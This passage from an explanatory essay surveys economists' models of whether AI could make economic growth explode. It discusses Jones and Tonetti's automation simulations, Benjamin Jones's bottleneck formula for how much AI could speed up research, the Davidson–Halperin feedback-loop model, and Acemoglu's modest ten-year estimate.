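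Jones and Tonetti run both simulations under three assumptions about the last tasks: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. If automation continues at its past pace, the choice makes almost no difference for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines do everything, and falls toward 0.5% a year if people keep 3% of tasks. So whether some jobs will always need a human, which took up much of Davidson's argument, matters this century only if automation is much faster than it has been.

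The simulations differ in the strength of the feedback from output to research and back, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. A 1% rise in total output pays for extra research and automation that eventually raise output per person by Φ percent. As with the feedback loop in the chapter by Aghion and colleagues, growth explodes when Φ is above 1, while below 1 it settles at a steady rate that depends on population growth. Φ is 0.95 if past trends continue and 2.06 if all machines improve like computers.

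A value of 0.95 is very close to the line. With the population growing by 1% a year, it implies that growth will eventually reach 19% a year, though only after a very long time. At 0.97, the same formula gives 32%, which would pass the threshold for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation for Φ that uses only a few measured quantities:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

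At the historical automation rate of 1.7%, this comes to about 1 if σ = 0.3 and 1.3 if σ = 0.5. The long-run forecast therefore changes from steady to explosive growth within the range of reasonable values for σ.

This has already happened between drafts. The January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), used σ = 0.5 and had a single simulation based on the past, with a Φ of 1.40. Growth did explode in that simulation, but a rough calculation put infinite output 178 years away. The forecast for the nearer future hardly changed, with output in 2060 at 19% above trend in January and 13% in March. The equivalent figure in Jones's May 2026 slides was 15%. The simulation based on computers changed more, with growth of about 13% in 2040 instead of nearly 10%. If automation keeps its historical pace, a forecast of slow acceleration over the next few decades is therefore much more robust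 than any long-run forecast.

### Is the problem the model or its inputs?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey accepts the work as an account of past growth but doubts it will persuade anyone who expects AI to be different. Most of Coey's objections are to the model's structure.

One objection is that the model assumes new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. In reality, removing a bottleneck can earn someone a great deal, so we would expect researchers to target bottlenecks. This is a good objection, but firms had the same incentive between 1950 and 2023, and the historical automation rate already includes whatever they achieved. AI would change the forecast only if it made bottlenecks easier to remove than they were before.

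Coey also points out that the model has only one stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself while progress elsewhere stays slow. This gap matters because if φ is much higher for chips or software than for the whole economy, as the evidence on chips suggested, a single average could hide the feedback loop that people who expect explosive growth have in mind. But a loop confined to software would still be subject to the limit in the static formula, and would need to spread to other tasks before it could raise growth for long.

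Another suggestion is to add digital workers, which investors could multiply much as they now build machines. The model can already include them, since it counts a task as automated whenever capital does it more cheaply than a person. But digital workers might speed up automation if the same system can take over hundreds of tasks at once.

The assumption that either a machine or a person does all of each task may also be too pessimistic. Coey notes that people often work with AI on the same task. If AI made nurses or electricians better at the tasks that remain, human improvement could exceed 0.5% a year. This would matter most if people always keep some tasks, because growth would then eventually fall to the rate at which people improve.

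Coey's remaining objection concerns the input φ, which AI may raise by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. If φ rose from −2 to −1 and nothing else changed, Φ in the simulation based on the past would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. Coey does not estimate how much AI will raise φ, and concedes that such extensions are far easier to propose than to build into a working model.

A reader can also accept every equation and reject the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti describe their simulations as two extremes, with reality likely to fall between them. But their data end between 2017 and 2023, and their fast case begins with machines taking over about 4% of the remaining tasks each year, a rate at which automating half of them takes 17 years. In Davidson's median run, AI becomes capable of cognitive tasks far faster than that. Someone who also expects general-purpose robots by about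 2030 would put a far higher automation rate into the model and get a far earlier explosion. A low σ would not prevent it, because σ limits growth only while some essential tasks remain hard to improve. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building and caring for a dementia patient through a confused night. Data on past growth cannot show whether robots will soon be able to do such work, because that is an engineering question.

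Simulated growth depends heavily on the assumed pace of automation, even over a few years. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues consider, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and US growth reaches 15% a year. That is more than double the 6% that the computer-based simulation gives for the same year. They keep σ at 0.5, leave out advances in robotics, and find that faster research adds little. They attach no probability to the scenario.

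## Why do many economists doubt that AI will transform growth?

Many economists find such scenarios hard to believe because US growth has been so steady. Income per person has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Charles Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that apparently none of these inventions changed the long-run growth rate (published version, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

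Some inventions raise the level of productivity without permanently raising its growth rate. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the example of the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until the market was full. They expect longer-lasting effects from technologies that spread widely and lead to many further inventions. Computers surely fit that description. Yet growth is still about 2% a year, even though the machine on an ordinary desk has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Charles Jones explains this by weak links, the slow tasks that limit the whole process. In his example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

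Charles Jones's February 2026 slides also offer a gloomier reading, in which growth might have slowed without these inventions and AI may be just the latest one needed to keep it at 2%. This fits the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

### What would make AI different?

The economist Matt Clancy relied heavily on this history in *The Great Inflection?*, his 2023 debate with Besiroglu. He used a simple version of the research model by Aghion and colleagues. Suppose 2% growth requires inventors to complete a long list of tasks, and each task takes 1% more hours every year because discoveries get harder. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year and the people who did them retrain, every remaining task gets about 1% more labor. The two effects cancel, so growth stays at 2%. Growth rises sharply only if automation speeds up a great deal or reaches every task.

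Besiroglu agreed, but he expects AI to bring faster and eventually full automation. Earlier machines usually took over one small piece of production, and firms had to reorganize everything around it. An AI that could do whatever a person can might take over many tasks at once. More computing power could also replace some of the engineering that automation used to require, and the computing power used to train AI systems had been doubling every six months. Clancy noted that a decade of such increases had not yet sped up the economy.

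Erdil and Besiroglu see a deeper difference in that AI, unlike any earlier technology, would make it possible to accumulate labor itself. This is a good reason not to treat the last 150 years as decisive, but it applies only to AI that can replace people in almost all work. Until then, AI still needs people to work alongside it, as earlier machines did, and the comparison with electricity holds.

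Clancy thinks "a billion little bottlenecks" will keep AI from getting that far quickly. Crops take a season to grow, and drug trials have to wait for diseases to progress. Where nobody has written down how to do a job, an AI may have to learn it at the pace of a human apprentice. Some intelligence would also go into contests that produce nothing overall, such as rival advertising campaigns or patent fights. He doesn't expect any one of these obstacles to prevent explosive growth, but he expects them to add up.

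Besiroglu replied that a richer economy could pay to avoid much of the waiting. A company could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and simulations could replace some experiments. Clancy reasonably called such answers speculative, but his own list is also a forecast about what AI will fail to overcome.

Clancy and Besiroglu defined explosive growth as growth of at least ten times the past century's average rate, lasting at least a decade. Assuming AI that can do most or all human tasks, Clancy gave explosive growth a 10% to 20% chance and Besiroglu gave it 65%. By the end of their discussion, Besiroglu was defending a range of 25% to 75%.

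Charles Jones is less skeptical than his use of history suggests, and he still thinks growth may well accelerate. In the February slides, he predicts that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but says the change may take 30 years instead of five. He adds that weak links could make the dangers arrive sooner while delaying the benefits, because an attacker has to break only one link.

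### Benjamin Jones's case against 30% growth

Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the chapter with Aghion, is more doubtful. In a review of Davidson's 2021 report, he called growth of 30% a year "very unlikely".

Davidson argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and so might rise tenfold again, to 30%. Jones objected that the ratio depends on the starting point. If growth in some earlier period was 0.03%, it has since risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the increase is infinite. He thinks history shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points. Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out 3% growth. That is a good reply to anyone who dismisses 30% out of hand, but as Davidson acknowledged, it does not show that 30% is possible.

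Another of Jones's objections applies even if machines can do every task. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster, and could make traffic worse. To raise productivity a thousandfold, someone would have to invent a different way to travel and then replace the roads, vehicles and airports, which the owners of the old equipment would resist.

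Davidson suggested that much of the growth could come without new infrastructure. Some people consume more than $1 million a year, about a hundred times the world average, so bringing everyone up to their level would raise output a hundredfold. Jones replied that this was catch-up growth, and that most countries already fail to use the best existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights. He saw no argument that AI would solve those problems. Davidson answered that AI could at least supply the skilled labor that poor countries lack. His claim about infrastructure is still hard to accept, since people who spend $1 million a year buy large houses and travel a lot, and both require infrastructure.

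Jones and Davidson also disagreed about how much AI could raise output before bottlenecks limited growth. Jones said that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculated that output would quadruple, which would take a little over five years at 30% annual growth.

The gap comes from small differences in assumptions. Davidson set σ at 2/3. In the ten-task economy, if five tasks become unlimited and nobody changes jobs, output quadruples at σ = 2/3 but only doubles at σ = 1/2. To get Jones's 50% gain at σ = 1/2, the automated tasks must make up only a third of spending at the start, as they would if machines had already made them cheap.

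By the end of the exchange, Jones had softened a little. Growth of 30% a year for a century would make people 250 billion times richer, which he considered practically the same as infinity, but he found a decade of such growth "more plausible".

### How much could AI speed up research?

If AI can't raise growth for long by producing existing goods more cheaply, it might still do so by speeding up invention. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) asks how much faster AI would make a research field advance for each dollar spent. His answer depends on the share of research tasks that AI can perform, how productive it is at them, and the strength of bottlenecks, which σ measures.

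Suppose machines already do a share γ of the tasks in a field and account for a share s of its spending. They then become λ times as productive, and AI takes over more tasks until people keep only a fraction h of the ones they do now. In the notation used so far, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

[s·λ^(σ−1)·(1 − h·(1 − γ))/γ + h·(1 − s)]^(−1/(1−σ))

The first term inside the brackets represents the machines' tasks and shrinks toward zero as machines improve. The second represents the human tasks and shrinks only when people keep fewer of them, however much the machines improve.

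In Jones's main example, σ = 1/2, and machines do half the tasks and account for a third of the spending. If AI takes over 90% of the human tasks and machines become infinitely productive, the first term disappears. The second term is 0.1 × 2/3, or 1/15, so progress becomes 15² = 225 times faster. If AI takes over only 25% of the human tasks, the second term is 1/2, and progress becomes just four times faster, even with infinitely productive machines. The table applies his formula to other cases.

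| Human research tasks taken over by AI | Machines no better | Machines 10 times better | Machines 100 times better | Machines infinitely better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | unlimited |

Jones counts AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times faster. To do that, AI must take over at least 53% of the human tasks, no matter how intelligent it is. If it takes over 80%, machines that are about ten times better are nearly enough. Jones applies this to the prediction of Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If more than about half of the human work in a field has to happen outside a computer, those geniuses cannot make progress in that field ten times faster.

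These numbers are less pessimistic than Jones's reputation as a skeptic might suggest. They grow as quickly as Erdil and Besiroglu's because laboratories in his model can also shift resources to the tasks people still do. But they describe only the initial jump in the speed of progress, and they hold only if every research machine improves. Laboratories also need telescopes, centrifuges and buildings. If AI performs only half of the machines' tasks and takes over none from people, infinite intelligence speeds up progress by 44% instead of 125%.

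Jones adds that bottlenecks slow progress within each research field and again when the economy combines the results of many fields. In both cases, the slowest parts matter most. A huge acceleration in software design would therefore raise growth much less than a smaller one across medicine, construction and energy.

The best evidence for Jones's choice of σ comes from his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated how team members' abilities combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and found a typical σ of about 1/2. But differences between colleagues may not show how easily an AI's work on one task makes up for slow progress on another. Jones also argues that statistical software does in a minute what would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. That argument is weaker, because progress in economics is hard to measure and its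 questions may have become harder.

Jones doubts a tenfold acceleration but still thinks AI could matter a great deal. If it raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, against about 15 times without it. In an April 2026 talk, *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones gave another reason for optimism. AI might help with the services that Baumol thought would hold growth back, such as legal work and medical diagnosis, which earlier machines barely improved.

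### A feedback loop with and without bottlenecks

Jones takes the research budget as given. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the budget grow with the economy. Its model has two feedback loops. In one, progress in each field makes research in other fields more productive, so better chips help people write better AI software, which helps them design better chips. In the other, higher output pays for more research and more computers to run AI workers. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

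The economic loop matters because faster research may not be enough to transform growth. In a 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

Checking the condition requires labor's share of income, the returns to research in each technology, and the share of tasks AI has taken over in each sector. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, finds that the threshold is low. If AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% is enough for explosive growth, and 8% doubles the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in producing final goods, because returns to research have fallen much more slowly for hardware than elsewhere.

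The 13% figure depends on setting σ to 1, which removes bottlenecks. Suppose AI workers do one of the economy's ten tasks, and their number keeps doubling. At σ = 1, every doubling raises total output by 7.2%. At σ = 1/2, the first doubling adds 5.3%, the second 2.7% and the third 1.4%. The loop weakens as AI workers become plentiful, and soon an extra dollar spent on them returns less than a dollar.

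History is also a reason not to take the threshold literally. At the pace Jones and Tonetti estimated for American business, machines have taken over another 13% of the remaining tasks about every eight years since 1950. Even at half that pace, the economy should have crossed the threshold several times, yet growth did not explode.

Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important, but they show that growth can still explode if AI takes on new tasks fast enough. In the example, AI workers would have to move into a second and third task before their output in the first lost most of its value. Clancy and Besiroglu reached the same condition without the mathematics. The most dramatic result in the Davidson paper, infinite output within six years if AI takes over all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, comes from a simple calculation that leaves out bottlenecks.

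Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions another common assumption, that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up technology by the same proportion. Research can use more people only if someone can divide it into useful pieces and combine the results. A billion AI researchers may therefore achieve less than the models predict, though the article still predicts a technological explosion from automated research.

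### What AI can do in research so far

AI already does some narrow research tasks extremely well. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins on a large scale and far more cheaply than people could. DeepMind's GNoME proposed about ten times as many apparently stable materials as were known before. But drug designers who know a protein's shape still have many experimental steps to complete, so Benjamin Jones doesn't expect AlphaFold to speed up the discovery of cancer drugs tenfold.

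Jones suggests measuring what share of a field's tasks AI can do with tests such as PaperBench, in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. The work is divided into 8,316 separately graded tasks, and Jones reports in his 2025 paper that the best system could do 21% of them. That figure is probably too low by now, but replicating a paper doesn't require having the idea for it.

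In Jones's terms, AI is already more productive than experts at some important research tasks, but it does not yet do all the tasks that a new invention requires. His table shows that doing a few tasks extremely well speeds up research much less than doing most of them fairly well. For the same reason, Jones thinks a superintelligent AI could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, but might do much less for drug development or particle physics, where experiments make up a large part of the work.

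### Why ten-year forecasts don't settle the question

Economists who forecast the next decade usually expect modest gains from AI. The best-known low estimate, from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), is that AI will raise TFP by about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Acemoglu reached this figure by multiplying the share of GDP in tasks he expected AI to affect, about 4.6%, by the expected cost savings on those tasks, about 14%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024) applied the same method with a different reading of the evidence and estimated about 0.7 points a year, with a range from 0.07 to 1.24.

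The two estimates differ tenfold because they rest on different assumptions about how many tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each. The method cannot show whether AI will eventually do half of all tasks or all of them, because the economist chooses that share as an input. It also leaves out the feedback between output and research. Acemoglu could be right about limited automation even if Erdil and Besiroglu are right about what happens when AI replaces nearly everyone.

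A slow decade also wouldn't prove that growth will stay slow. In the earlier example where machines take over one of ten tasks every five years, growth averages 4.6% a year over the first ten years but becomes explosive three decades later.
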